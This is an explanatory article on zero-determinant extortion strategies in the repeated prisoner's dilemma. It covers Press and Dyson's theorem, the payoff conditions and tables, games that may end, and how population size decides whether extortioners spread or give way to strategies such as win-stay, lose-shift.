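# How extortion strategies evolve in populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma

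## Repeated games and evolving populations

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players meet again and again, and each time choose whether to help the other at some cost to themselves. Biologists, economists and political scientists have long used the game to study how cooperation can arise among self-interested individuals. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that some simple strategies let one player hold the other to an unfair share of the gains, which researchers had generally assumed was impossible. A player who uses one of these extortion strategies can ensure that every gain her opponent makes brings her a larger one.

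Their result concerns two players. It leaves open whether players who can force an unfair split on an opponent will take over a larger population, where people drop strategies that do badly and take up ones that do well.

### The game and its payoffs

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D) without knowing what the other will do. Each player gets the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

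The simplest version is the donation game. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, with b larger than c; defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs to the player on the left are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 2 | S = −1 |
| **Player defects** | T = 3 | P = 0 |

Defecting saves a player the cost of 1, whatever the other player does. In a single round, two players who each look after their own payoff will therefore both defect and get 0, although each could have had 2 if both had cooperated.

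Repetition changes this because a player can make her next move depend on the last one. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) illustrates this with grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. Against it, a player who defects collects 3 once and nothing afterwards, while one who keeps cooperating collects 2 in every round. If δ is the chance that another round follows, the expected totals are 3 and 2/(1 − δ), so cooperating earns more when δ exceeds 1/3, which is c/b. The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that round, and the same reasoning would then apply to the round before it, and so on back to the first.

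Grim trigger is one of many possible arrangements. Under the folk theorem, a general result about repeated games, players who care enough about the future can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both of them more than P. Each such pair can be sustained as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. The pairs include unequal splits, so theory had never ruled out two players settling into an unfair outcome. The surprise in 2012 was that one player could impose one. The folk theorem also doesn't indicate which equilibrium players will reach, and predicting that requires an account of how they acquire their strategies.

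### Strategies as four probabilities

Most work on extortion assumes infinitely many rounds, compares average payoffs per round, and restricts players to memory-one strategies. A memory-one player considers only the previous round, which has four possible outcomes: CC, CD, DC, and DD, with her own move listed first. Her strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome.

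Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0). It cooperates after CC and DC, where the other player cooperated, and defects after CD and DD. Always cooperating (All C) is (1, 1, 1, 1) and always defecting (All D) is (0, 0, 0, 0). Win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). It repeats its last move after a win (a payoff of 2 or 3) and changes it after a loss (a payoff of −1 or 0), so it cooperates only when both players made the same move in the previous round.

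Two such strategies together determine how often each of the four outcomes comes up in the long run, and so what each player earns on average. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, give formulas for every pairing of the classic strategies. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player in each row earns:

| Strategy | Probabilities | Against tit for tat | Against win-stay, lose-shift | Against All C | Against All D |
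|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| All C | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| All D | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

Occasional mistakes explain some of these numbers. Two tit for tat players who never erred would cooperate forever and earn 2 each per round. But a single accidental defection starts a series of alternating reprisals that only another accident can end. Over a long enough game, all four outcomes occur equally often, so each player averages 1, the mean of 2, −1, 3 and 0. Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation after a mistake. The player who got −1 switches to defection and the one who got 3 keeps defecting, so both get 0 in the next round and then switch back to cooperation. Against All C, a win-stay, lose-shift player who defects by accident gets 3 and keeps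 defecting until the next accident.

Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a memory-one opponent. For any strategy that uses a long history, there is a memory-one strategy, described by just four numbers, that produces exactly the same average scores against that opponent. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, add that in a population, players with long memories also meet each other, and their scores in those matches may well depend on how much they remember.

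Tit for tat became famous by winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, in which every submitted program played every other. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the second tournament's 63 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the reruns, and Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of it, won 31 percent. They also found that the original set of entries was especially favourable to tit for tat.

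So a strategy's success depends on what the others are playing. The tournaments also show that winning each match is different from doing well overall. A tit for tat player never outscores her opponent, since she defects only after the opponent has. Players with more aggressive strategies beat her by a little but, as Roemheld points out, earn much less when they face one another.

### How a population plays

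Evolutionary game theory replaces the tournament's fixed list of entries with a population whose make-up changes. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price gave the theory its present form in the 1970s. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) describe two interpretations of it in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. In the genetic interpretation, individuals inherit their strategies, and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, individuals imitate others who are doing better. Individuals don't need to analyse the game under either interpretation. Studies of extortion mostly use imitation.

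In a population of M players, each player has a fixed strategy, plays a long repeated game with every other player, and averages the payoffs. If M is 10, with four players using tit for tat and six using All D, each tit for tat player earns 1 from each of the other three tit for tat players and 0 from each of the six defectors, an average of 1/3. Each defector earns 0 from everybody. A tit for tat player has only three partners of her own kind because nobody plays against herself. This has little effect in a large population but a large effect in a small one, where it gives extortioners a chance to spread.

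Next, someone may change strategy. Hilbe and colleagues pick two players at random, A and B, with average payoffs PA and PB. A adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[s(PA − PB)]).

If the two do equally well, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as B's advantage grows. The selection strength, s, determines how much a difference in payoff matters. At s = 0 payoffs have no effect, and the probability is always one half. In the population of ten, a defector who compares herself with a tit for tat player switches with probability 0.58 if s = 1 and 0.97 if s = 10. A tit for tat player who compares herself with a defector makes the opposite switch with probability 0.42 if s = 1 and 0.03 if s = 10. Players therefore sometimes copy a worse strategy, and under weak selection (s close to 0) they do so almost as often as they copy a better one. A strategy can become more or less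 common by chance alone, which biologists call drift.

Copying can only spread strategies that somebody already uses, so models add mutation, in which a player adopts a random strategy with a small probability μ. The mutation rate can matter as much as the payoffs. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) tests essentially the same copying rule at a range of mutation rates, in donation games where a cooperator gives up nearly as much as the other player gains. With 1,000 players and strong selection, mutation rates between 0.5 and 5 percent kept the population cooperative nearly all the time. Below 0.01 percent, the population spent more time in defection than in cooperation, because a population of defectors can't become cooperative until mutation introduces a strategy like tit for tat.

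### Takeover and stability

When mutations are rare, each new strategy either dies out or spreads to everyone before the next one appears. A new strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it spreads from a single player to the whole population. If the new strategy is neither better nor worse than the old one, each of the M players in the population is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everyone eventually shares, so the fixation probability is 1/M. Selection favours the takeover if the probability is above 1/M.

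For the imitation rule above, Traulsen and Hauert derive the exact value. Let d(j) be the average payoff of the new strategy minus that of the old one when j players use the new one. At that point the number of users is exp[−s·d(j)] times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. Chaining these ratios together from the first convert to the last gives

fixation probability = 1 / (1 + Σ exp[−s(d(1) + … + d(k))]), summed over k from 1 to M − 1.

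With s = 1, a single tit for tat player among nine defectors has no one to cooperate with and earns 0 like everybody else, so at first only drift can spread her strategy. Once a second player has copied her, the two earn something from each other and selection favors them. The formula gives her strategy a fixation probability of about 21 percent, twice the neutral 10 percent. A lone defector among nine tit for tat players reaches fixation about 0.4 percent of the time. A single All C player among nine defectors has roughly one chance in 220,000, since she earns less than the defectors at every stage. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, starts from the problem that selection opposes a lone cooperator among defectors.

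As M grows, random fluctuations even out and the population's course becomes predictable. The usual description of an infinitely large population is the replicator dynamics, an equation under which the share x of players using a strategy changes at the rate

x × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff in the population).

A strategy's share of the population grows if it does better than average and shrinks if it does worse. In a mix of All C and All D, the share x of All C changes at the rate −x(1 − x). This is negative whenever both strategies are present, so All C always declines. In a mix of tit for tat and All D, the share x of tit for tat changes at the rate x²(1 − x), which is always positive but very small while tit for tat is rare.

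A related question is whether a strategy that everybody already uses can keep newcomers out. Maynard Smith's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) presents it, is the evolutionarily stable strategy. Its users must earn more against each other than any mutant earns against them. If a mutant ties on that count, they must earn more against the mutant than mutants earn against each other. All D fails on the second clause. A tit for tat mutant ties with the defectors at 0, but two such mutants earn 1 from each other while a defector gets 0 from either of them. Win-stay, lose-shift passes, at least against the other three strategies in the table: its users get 2 from each other, and the most an intruder can get from them is the 1.5 that goes to All D. (This depends on b being more than twice c.)

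The definition assumes an infinite population. In a finite population, a mutant can always take over by chance, so Stewart and Plotkin use a weaker standard: a strategy is robust if no mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/M.

### Two meanings of "evolutionary"

The word "evolutionary" in the title of Press and Dyson's paper describes a single player in one long game who keeps adjusting her strategy to raise her own score, without considering her opponent's aims. Press and Dyson admitted that this usage was loose and that Darwinian evolution in a population does not strictly fit it. In the population models, by contrast, each player keeps the same strategy throughout a game and until she copies someone else's, so the mix of strategies in the population evolves.

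Hilbe and colleagues stress the difference because it directly affects extortion. An extortioner who faces a single learner can wait while the learner gradually finds that giving in raises her own payoff, and she never becomes an extortioner herself by doing so. In a population, players copy successful strategies, so extortioners who do well will soon be playing against each other.

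## How one player can enforce an unequal split

Suppose a player in the donation game uses the strategy (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0). She cooperates with probability 5/7 if the other player cooperated in the last round, and always defects if he defected. Each time he cooperates, he loses 1 and she gains 3. Her response in the next round gives him 5/7 × 3 = 15/7 on average, and she loses an average of 5/7. His net gain is therefore 8/7, and hers is 16/7. When he defects, she gains nothing and gives him nothing in the next round. So however often he cooperates, and in whatever pattern, her long-run payoff is twice his.

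His average payoff is 8/7 times the share of rounds in which he cooperates, so his best reply is All C. He then earns 8/7 per round and she earns 16/7. If both had always cooperated, each would have earned 2. He therefore gets 6/7 less per round than under mutual cooperation, while she gets only 2/7 more, because her defections reduce their combined payoff.

### The conditions on the four probabilities

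Press came across such strategies by accident while using a computer to search for stable pairs of memory-one strategies. His program kept crashing, as he recalled in an exchange on the website Edge, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012). The program assumed that a player's strategy always affects his own score, which was false at the points where it crashed. Press showed Dyson what he had, and a day later Dyson sent back the general equations.

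Call her long-run payoff PI and his PII. She chooses three numbers, α, β and γ, and sets her four probabilities of cooperating so that they meet these conditions:

| Last round (her move first) | Her payoff | His payoff | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | R | R | pCC − 1 = αR + βR + γ |
| CD | S | T | pCD − 1 = αS + βT + γ |
| DC | T | S | pDC = αT + βS + γ |
| DD | P | P | pDD = αP + βP + γ |

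The left side of each equation is the change in her probability of cooperating from one round to the next. After CC or CD she has just cooperated, so the probability goes from 1 to pCC or pCD. After DC or DD it goes from 0 to pDC or pDD. The right side combines the payoffs that the two players have just received. Press and Dyson proved that a player who meets all four conditions enforces the relation

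αPI + βPII + γ = 0

whatever the other player does.

Hilbe and colleagues give a short proof, based on a 1997 method by Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund. The expected change in her probability of cooperating from a given round to the next is the average of the four left sides, weighted by how likely each outcome is in the given round. By the conditions, this equals the same weighted average of the four right sides, which is α times her expected payoff in that round, plus β times his, plus γ.

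Adding up these changes over the first N rounds cancels the intermediate values and leaves her final probability of cooperating minus her initial one. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the total stays between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts, and the total divided by N approaches zero as N grows. The total divided by N also equals α times her average payoff, plus β times his, plus γ, so this combination must approach zero too.

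The proof assumes nothing about the other player, who might remember a thousand rounds or change strategy after every move. The other player's strategy affects how often each outcome occurs, but the relation holds for any mix of outcomes.

The name "zero-determinant" comes from Press and Dyson's original proof, which expresses the payoffs through a determinant, a number computed from a square grid of numbers. A determinant is zero if one column is a multiple of another. One player alone controls one of the columns and can make the determinant zero by making that column a multiple of the column of payoffs.

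Many choices of α, β and γ are impossible because they would require probabilities below 0 or above 1. In the donation game, Hilbe and colleagues show that a memory-one strategy is zero-determinant exactly when pCC + pDD = pCD + pDC. Win-stay, lose-shift fails this test, since 1 + 1 is not 0 + 0. Every strategy that responds only to the other player's last move passes, including All D, whose user gains 3 each time the other player loses 1, so PI = −3PII. Enforcing a linear relation is therefore not remarkable in itself, but the slope matters. Against All D, the other player can raise the user's payoff only by lowering his own, whereas against an extortioner he raises the user's payoff whenever he raises his own.

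### Fixing the other player's score

If α = 0, her own payoff drops out of the relation, which leaves PII = −γ/β, so she has fixed the other player's payoff. Strategies that do this are called equalizers. Against the equalizer (2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3), for example, he averages 1 per round whatever he does, because cooperating loses him 1 and brings an expected 2 in the next round, while defecting loses him nothing and brings an expected 1.

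An equalizer can fix the other player's payoff at any value from P to R. In this game, (1/3, 0, 1/3, 0) fixes it at 0 and (1, 2/3, 1, 2/3) fixes it at 2. Sigmund and Nowak, who had worked on equalizers in the 1990s, wrote in the Edge exchange that they had known of these strategies but not of the much larger family they belong to. Press and Dyson also saw that a player could steer what her opponent learns by switching slowly between equalizers to reward any feature she liked in his last thousand moves.

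She can't fix her own payoff in the same way. Against All D she earns at most 0, and against All C at least 2, so no strategy gives her the same payoff against both.

### Claiming a larger share

For extortion she sets β = −χα and γ = −(α + β)P. The relation becomes

PI − P = χ(PII − P),

which makes her surplus χ times his. With χ = 2 and the payoffs of the donation game, the four conditions reduce to

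pCC = 1 − 2α, pCD = 1 − 7α, pDC = 5α, pDD = 0.

Any α above 0 and up to 1/7 works. The largest value gives (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0), the strategy at the start of this section. Half that value gives (6/7, 1/2, 5/14, 0), which enforces the same split but responds less sharply to his last move. The last probability is zero for every extortioner, so after mutual defection she never cooperates until he has.

How much should she demand? With Hilbe and colleagues' formulas, b = 3 and c = 1, the results against All C are:

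| Extortion factor χ | How often she cooperates | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit for tat) | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 71% | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 42% | 2.58 | 0.26 |
| No upper limit | approaches 33% | approaches 2.67 | approaches 0 |

Raising χ from 2 to 10 increases her payoff by 0.29 per round and lowers his by 0.88. It also weakens his incentive to cooperate, since he would get 0 by defecting. Press and Dyson also point out that she can't be too greedy, because she has to leave him something.

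They also simulated their "evolutionary" opponent, letting him change his strategy in small steps that raised his own score. They used the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they plotted, he ended up giving the extortioner her maximum score of 3.94 per round, while he earned 1.59. They tried many more runs and found no exception, but they didn't prove that every such path leads to her maximum score.

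### Accepting or refusing

That opponent treats the extortioner as part of his surroundings. Press and Dyson contrast him with a player who has a "theory of mind", meaning one who sees that she could change her strategy. Such a player may defect, accepting a loss in the hope that she will lower her demand. With χ = 2, defecting lowers his payoff by 8/7 per round and hers by 16/7.

The two are then playing an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. In experiments, people often reject low offers, even though accepting would earn them more.

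Refusal works only if the extortioner is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", he is only hurting himself. Her power depends on her commitment to the strategy as well as on its four probabilities. Press and Dyson's theorem that a long memory brings no advantage assumes that the opponent's memory-one strategy stays fixed. He refuses because he hopes she will change hers, so the theorem doesn't count against refusal. Later researchers found fixed strategies he can use to make greater extortion less profitable for her.

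Press and Dyson suggest a treaty for two players who both know about these strategies. Each uses an equalizer to give the other the full payoff for mutual cooperation. Neither can then gain by cheating, since neither controls their own score, and each can lower the other's as a penalty. Press said in the Edge exchange that he would regret it if readers took the paper as a defence of greed.

### Does extortion "dominate"?

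The title of the 2012 paper refers to strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent". In standard game theory, as Hilbe and colleagues point out, one strategy dominates another if it earns its user at least as much whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson mean that the extortioner earns at least as much as her opponent. The next table shows how much these claims differ for an extortioner with χ = 2. Its last column gives the most that any of the four classic strategies (tit for tat, All C, All D, and win-stay, lose-shift) would have earned against the same opponent.

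| Opponent | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns | Best classic strategy would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 0 | 0 | 2 (All C) |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.84 | 0.42 | 2 (win-stay, lose-shift) |
| All C | 2.29 | 1.14 | 3 (All D) |
| All D | 0 | 0 | 0 (All D or tit for tat) |
| Another extortioner | 0 | 0 | 1.14 (All C) |

The extortioner never earns less than her opponent, but she does as well as the best classic strategy only against All D, where nobody can earn more than 0. Against tit for tat, she enforces a payoff twice her opponent's while he enforces equal payoffs, so both earn 0. Against win-stay, lose-shift, she earns twice as much as her opponent, but she would have more than doubled her own payoff by playing his strategy. If extortion and win-stay, lose-shift were the only strategies available, win-stay, lose-shift would dominate extortion in the standard sense.

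Early publicity obscured the difference. In a commentary for Edge, the writer William Poundstone wrote that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all", reversing the lesson that many people had drawn from Axelrod's tournaments. The mathematician Mike Shulman (2012) objected a month later in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. He called the original paper astounding and its mathematics a discovery of the first order, but wrote that it did "not remotely" overturn the success of tit for tat.

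Shulman argued that tit for tat owes its success to high-scoring games with many players, whereas extortion works against a single opponent who adapts. A tit-for-tat player doesn't adapt. He keeps defecting against an extortioner, as someone who understood the ultimatum and refused it might, and goes straight back to cooperating if the extortioner relents.

Shulman also cited a tournament of about twenty strategies that Stewart and Plotkin ran for a commentary on the paper. An extortioner with χ = 2 won more matches but scored fewer total points than every other entrant except All D.

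Dyson drew a very different conclusion from the same tournament. He measured evolutionary success by wins, and wrote in the Edge exchange that "cooperation loses and defection wins." This doesn't fit the usual population models, in which players copy strategies that earn high payoffs, not those that win the most matches. In a very small population, however, narrow wins can still be enough for a strategy to succeed.

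### Games that may end

The proof assumes a very long game. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) works out what changes if, after each round, another follows only with probability δ. Since the game may end before the extortioner has returned her opponent's cooperation, she has to return it more reliably when the game continues. For χ = 2, her probability of returning cooperation rises from 5/7 to 5/(7δ), which is 0.89 if δ = 0.8. If δ = 5/7, the probability reaches 1, and she is playing tit for tat except that she opens with a defection. If δ is below 5/7, she would need a probability greater than 1, so she can't enforce the split.

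In the donation game, their threshold for any extortion factor is

δ ≥ (χc + b) / (χb + c).

A threshold of 5/7 corresponds to games that last 3.5 rounds on average. Milder extortion needs longer games. With χ = 1.1 the average must be at least 21.5 rounds, while with χ = 10 about 1.7 is enough. An extortioner has to make up for the favours she cannot return because the game ends. A greedy one can do this easily because she returns so few, whereas a mild one already returns nearly all of them. Extortion is possible only if δ exceeds c/b, here 1/3, the same threshold above which grim trigger makes cooperation worthwhile.

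Ichinose and Masuda also show that she must defect in the first round. If she cooperated, an opponent who always defects would gain 3 at her expense, and she could never get it back.

Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, proved that whatever a player can enforce with a strategy of any complexity, she can also enforce by looking back a single round. She needs to know only the other player's last move and the probabilities with which she chose her own. In the donation game, the other player's last move is enough. Press and Dyson had already shown that a longer memory doesn't help the victim escape.

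Dimou and McAvoy's formula gives the same threshold of 5/7 for χ = 2. They also proved that no player can guarantee exactly equal expected payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma that may end. Tit for tat guarantees them only in an endless game, because it cannot respond to a defection in a final round.

All these guarantees concern expected payoffs. In a single short game, chance can produce a very different split.

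In an endless game, average payoffs may never settle down. An opponent could alternate between cooperating and defecting, making each stretch three times as long as the last, and the averages would keep swinging. Earlier proofs assumed that this doesn't happen. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, removes the assumption and proves the stronger result that the total departure from the enforced relation, added up over all rounds so far, stays within a fixed bound however long the game lasts.

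For (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0) the bound is 7 points, the most by which her expected total can differ from twice his after any number of rounds. The gap reaches 7 if she opens by cooperating, he defects, and both defect from then on. Her total is then −1, and twice his is 6. He can gain at most a one-off advantage of this size by clever timing.

### Misread moves

Misreading the other player's moves causes more lasting trouble. Suppose the extortioner misreads one move in ten, and that payoffs depend on what the players really did. She now cooperates after 64 percent of his cooperations instead of 71 percent, and after 7 percent of his defections instead of none. Because she responds only to his last move, she still enforces a linear relation between their payoffs, but a different one. She earns 2.36 to his 0.93 if he always cooperates, but he outscores her if he always defects, earning 0.21 while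 she loses 0.07.

Adjusting the four probabilities can't fix this. Exact extortion requires her never to cooperate after mutual defection but sometimes to cooperate after exploiting a cooperator, and she can no longer reliably tell these situations apart. She keeps most of her leverage, though, because he still earns more by cooperating. With this strategy, that remains true until she misreads about 27 percent of his moves.

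## Why extortioners survive in small populations and fail in large ones

An extortioner who does well attracts imitators and then has to play against them. Because neither cooperates after mutual defection, two extortioners earn nothing from each other in the long run. How much this hurts them depends on how often they meet, which in turn depends on the size of the population.

Hilbe and colleagues worked out what an extortioner earns against each of the classic strategies. With b = 3 and c = 1, their formulas give these payoffs (the decimals are for χ = 2):

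| Player | Earns from own kind | Earns from an extortioner | Extortioner earns from this player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 8/(7χ + 5) = 0.42 | 8χ/(7χ + 5) = 0.84 |
| All C | 2 | 8/(3χ + 1) = 1.14 | 8χ/(3χ + 1) = 2.29 |
| All D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extortioner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a very large population, a newcomer meets almost only residents. Among extortioners, a win-stay, lose-shift player averages 0.42 and an All C player 1.14, while the extortioners get 0 from one another, so both strategies spread. Tit for tat also spreads once chance has produced a second user, as it does among defectors. Extortioners and All D players earn the same payoff, so only drift changes their numbers.

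An extortioner has fewer opportunities to spread. All C players copy her because she earns 2.29 among them while they earn 2. Win-stay, lose-shift players have no reason to copy her, because they earn 2 from each other, while she earns only 0.84 against each of them, even though she beats them by holding them to 0.42.

### Populations of two, three and ten

The smallest possible population has two players, as in the situation that Press and Dyson analysed. Suppose one extorts with χ = 2 and the other plays win-stay, lose-shift. The extortioner earns 0.84 and the other player earns 0.42. Under the copying rule described earlier, with s = 1, there is a 60 percent chance that both end up as extortioners, after which each earns 0. Two win-stay, lose-shift players would have earned 2 each, but in this population the only win-stay, lose-shift player has no one of the same kind to play against.

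Now put him among M − 1 extortioners. He gets 8/19 (0.42) from each of them, so that is his average. Each extortioner gets 16/19 from him and nothing from the other M − 2 extortioners, so her average is 16/19 divided by M − 1. He does better than she does if

8/19 > (16/19) / (M − 1), which means M > 3.

The extortioners share a single victim, however many of them there are. The table uses the fixation formula with s = 1 to show how the victim's chance of fixation changes with the number of extortioners.

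| Population size M | He earns | Each extortioner earns | Chance that his strategy takes over | Neutral chance (1/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 37% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 36% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 36% | 10% |

In a population of three, a lone win-stay, lose-shift player earns as much as each of the two extortioners. Selection already favours his strategy, because if a second player adopted it, the two would each earn 2 against each other. In a population of ten, a single extortioner among nine win-stay, lose-shift players takes over only about once in 1,000 attempts.

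The same reasoning covers other extortion factors. If a lone newcomer gets a surplus of x from each extortioner, each of them gets χx from him, and their average surplus is χx/(M − 1). He is ahead if M > 1 + χ. Hilbe and colleagues state this rule for win-stay, lose-shift, whose users also stay ahead of the extortioners at every later stage. Whether a lone newcomer is ahead doesn't depend on b, c or his strategy, as long as he gets some surplus from each extortioner.

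*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012), an early version of the same study, states more generally that a strategy's success in small populations depends on relative rather than absolute payoffs. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) expresses this as a correction to the payoffs, subtracting 1/M of the two players' combined earnings from what a player earns in a match. Part of the correction is there because she can't play against herself, and the rest because her opponent is also her competitor.

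After the correction, a point for her opponent harms a player 1/(M − 1) as much as a point of her own helps her. With two players the harm and the help are equal, so only the difference between their scores counts, but with 100 players the harm is only 1/99 of the help. A player who gains 1 by giving in to an extortioner gives the extortioner χ, which is worth doing if χ is less than M − 1. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen therefore reach the same threshold by a different argument, finding that extortion can be stable only if χ is greater than M − 1.

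### Greedier extortioners

By this rule, greedier extortioners can resist a lone newcomer in larger populations. With χ = 10, no lone newcomer can earn more than the extortioners until the population exceeds 11 players, and with χ = 100, until it exceeds 101. The extortioners are safe because they leave the newcomer almost nothing to gain, but they also earn nothing themselves when no newcomer is present.

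Hilbe and colleagues illustrate the effect of population size with χ = 100. A win-stay, lose-shift player then gets 0.01 from an extortioner and gives her 1.13. They compare two populations in which 40 percent of the players use win-stay, lose-shift:

| Population | Win-stay, lose-shift players earn | Extortioners earn |
|---|---|---|
| Five players (two and three) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Infinitely many | 0.81 | 0.45 |

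In the population of five, a win-stay, lose-shift player has one other win-stay, lose-shift player among its four opponents, while an extortioner has two. Extortioners therefore meet these cooperative opponents twice as often. In the infinite population with the same proportions, both types meet them 40 percent of the time.

Greed does much less to help extortioners spread. An extortioner can't get more than 1.14 from a win-stay, lose-shift player, whatever her extortion factor χ. In a population of four, the three win-stay, lose-shift residents average at least 1.33 each, so they have no reason to copy her, and residents of larger populations do even better. A very greedy extortioner (χ above 9) can enter and earn more than the residents only in a population of three. In populations of 4 to 100, therefore, extortioners with χ = 100 and win-stay, lose-shift players can each resist a lone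 newcomer of the other kind.

### Getting past the first step

A newcomer who starts out behind may still succeed if chance brings him a few companions. Take win-stay, lose-shift in a population of ten with χ = 100. One user earns less than the extortioners, and so do two, but three earn more. How big an obstacle this is depends on the selection strength s. The fixation formula gives these chances that a single win-stay, lose-shift player's strategy takes over a population of ten, where the neutral chance would be 10 percent:

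| Extortion factor | s = 1 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| χ = 2 | 36% | almost 100% |
| χ = 100 | 14% | about 1 in 800,000 |

At s = 100, players hardly ever copy someone who is doing worse, so a newcomer who starts behind stays alone and the rule M > 1 + χ acts as a real barrier. At s = 1, players copy someone who is doing worse often enough for the newcomer to overcome that barrier. For selection close to zero, Stewart and Plotkin give a simple criterion for whether selection favours a takeover. By this criterion, with b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours win-stay, lose-shift over every extortioner, whatever the value of χ, in any population of six or more.

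The threshold also depends on which strategies players can try. Stewart and Plotkin prove that, under weak selection, for any given extortioner there is a generous strategy that can replace it whenever the population size M exceeds 2. A suitable generous strategy cooperates fully with cooperators and concedes very little to anyone else.

A player who uses tit for tat but forgives one defection in 20 earns 0.002 against two extortioners with χ = 100, who average 0.10. If one of them copies him, the two forgiving players average 1.00 and the remaining extortioner 0.20. With s = 1, his strategy takes over the population in 39 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent under neutral selection. So M > 1 + χ is the condition for a lone newcomer to earn more than the extortioners, but it determines whether his strategy takes over only when selection is strong.

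### Living off unconditional cooperators

In a large population, All C players are the only group in the table that extortioners can invade. Extortioners can't replace them completely, because an All C player surrounded by extortioners earns more than the extortioners do. Let x be the share of extortioners, with χ = 2. Ignoring the tiny effect of players not playing against themselves, an extortioner earns 16/7 × (1 − x) and an All C player earns 2(1 − x) + 8/7 × x. The two are equal when x = 0.2. The share of extortioners rises when it is below this level and falls when it is above, because extortioners then meet each other too often.

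Everyone in this mixture earns 1.83, less than the 2 that All C players earned when they were the whole population. Hilbe and colleagues' formula for the balance shows that greedier extortioners reach a larger share of the population and lower everyone's payoff. With χ = 5, they make up half the population and everyone earns 1.25; with χ = 10, they make up 69 percent and everyone earns 0.79.

The balance lasts only until someone tries a different strategy. With χ = 2, a newcomer to the mixture would earn:

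| Newcomer | Earns | Compared with 1.83 |
|---|---|---|
| All D | 2.40 | enters |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.08 | enters |
| Tit for tat | 1.60 | stays out |

All D players take 3 from each unconditional cooperator and lose nothing to extortioners. Win-stay, lose-shift players get 2.5 from each unconditional cooperator and a little from extortioners. Hilbe and colleagues write that tit for tat can also invade, but this is impossible under their own payoffs for every extortion factor, because tit for tat players and extortioners both get 0 from extortioners, and extortioners get more from unconditional cooperators than tit for tat players do.

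### Ten million random strategies

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players could use any memory-one strategy. Mutations were rare, and each newcomer's four probabilities were random. They tested ten million newcomers in populations of 2 to 100 players, with b = 3, c = 1 and very strong selection (s = 100).

A random strategy almost never meets the conditions for extortion exactly. The researchers therefore measured how much time a population spent near extortion, treating each strategy's four probabilities as coordinates and counting every strategy within 0.1 of an extortionate one. They compared this with the proportion of all memory-one strategies that lie that close. Populations spent more time near extortion than this proportion would predict when they were small, and less when they had more than about ten players. Average payoffs rose with population size.

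This cut-off at ten is a different quantity from 1 + χ, because it covers strategies near extortion, both mild and greedy, facing every kind of newcomer. These strategies are a small part of all memory-one strategies, so a population may spend most of its time playing other strategies even where selection favours extortion.

Populations of more than 20 players spent over 98 percent of the time within a distance of 0.5 of win-stay, lose-shift, although only about 2 percent of memory-one strategies are that close to it. None of the strategies in that region is close to being zero-determinant.

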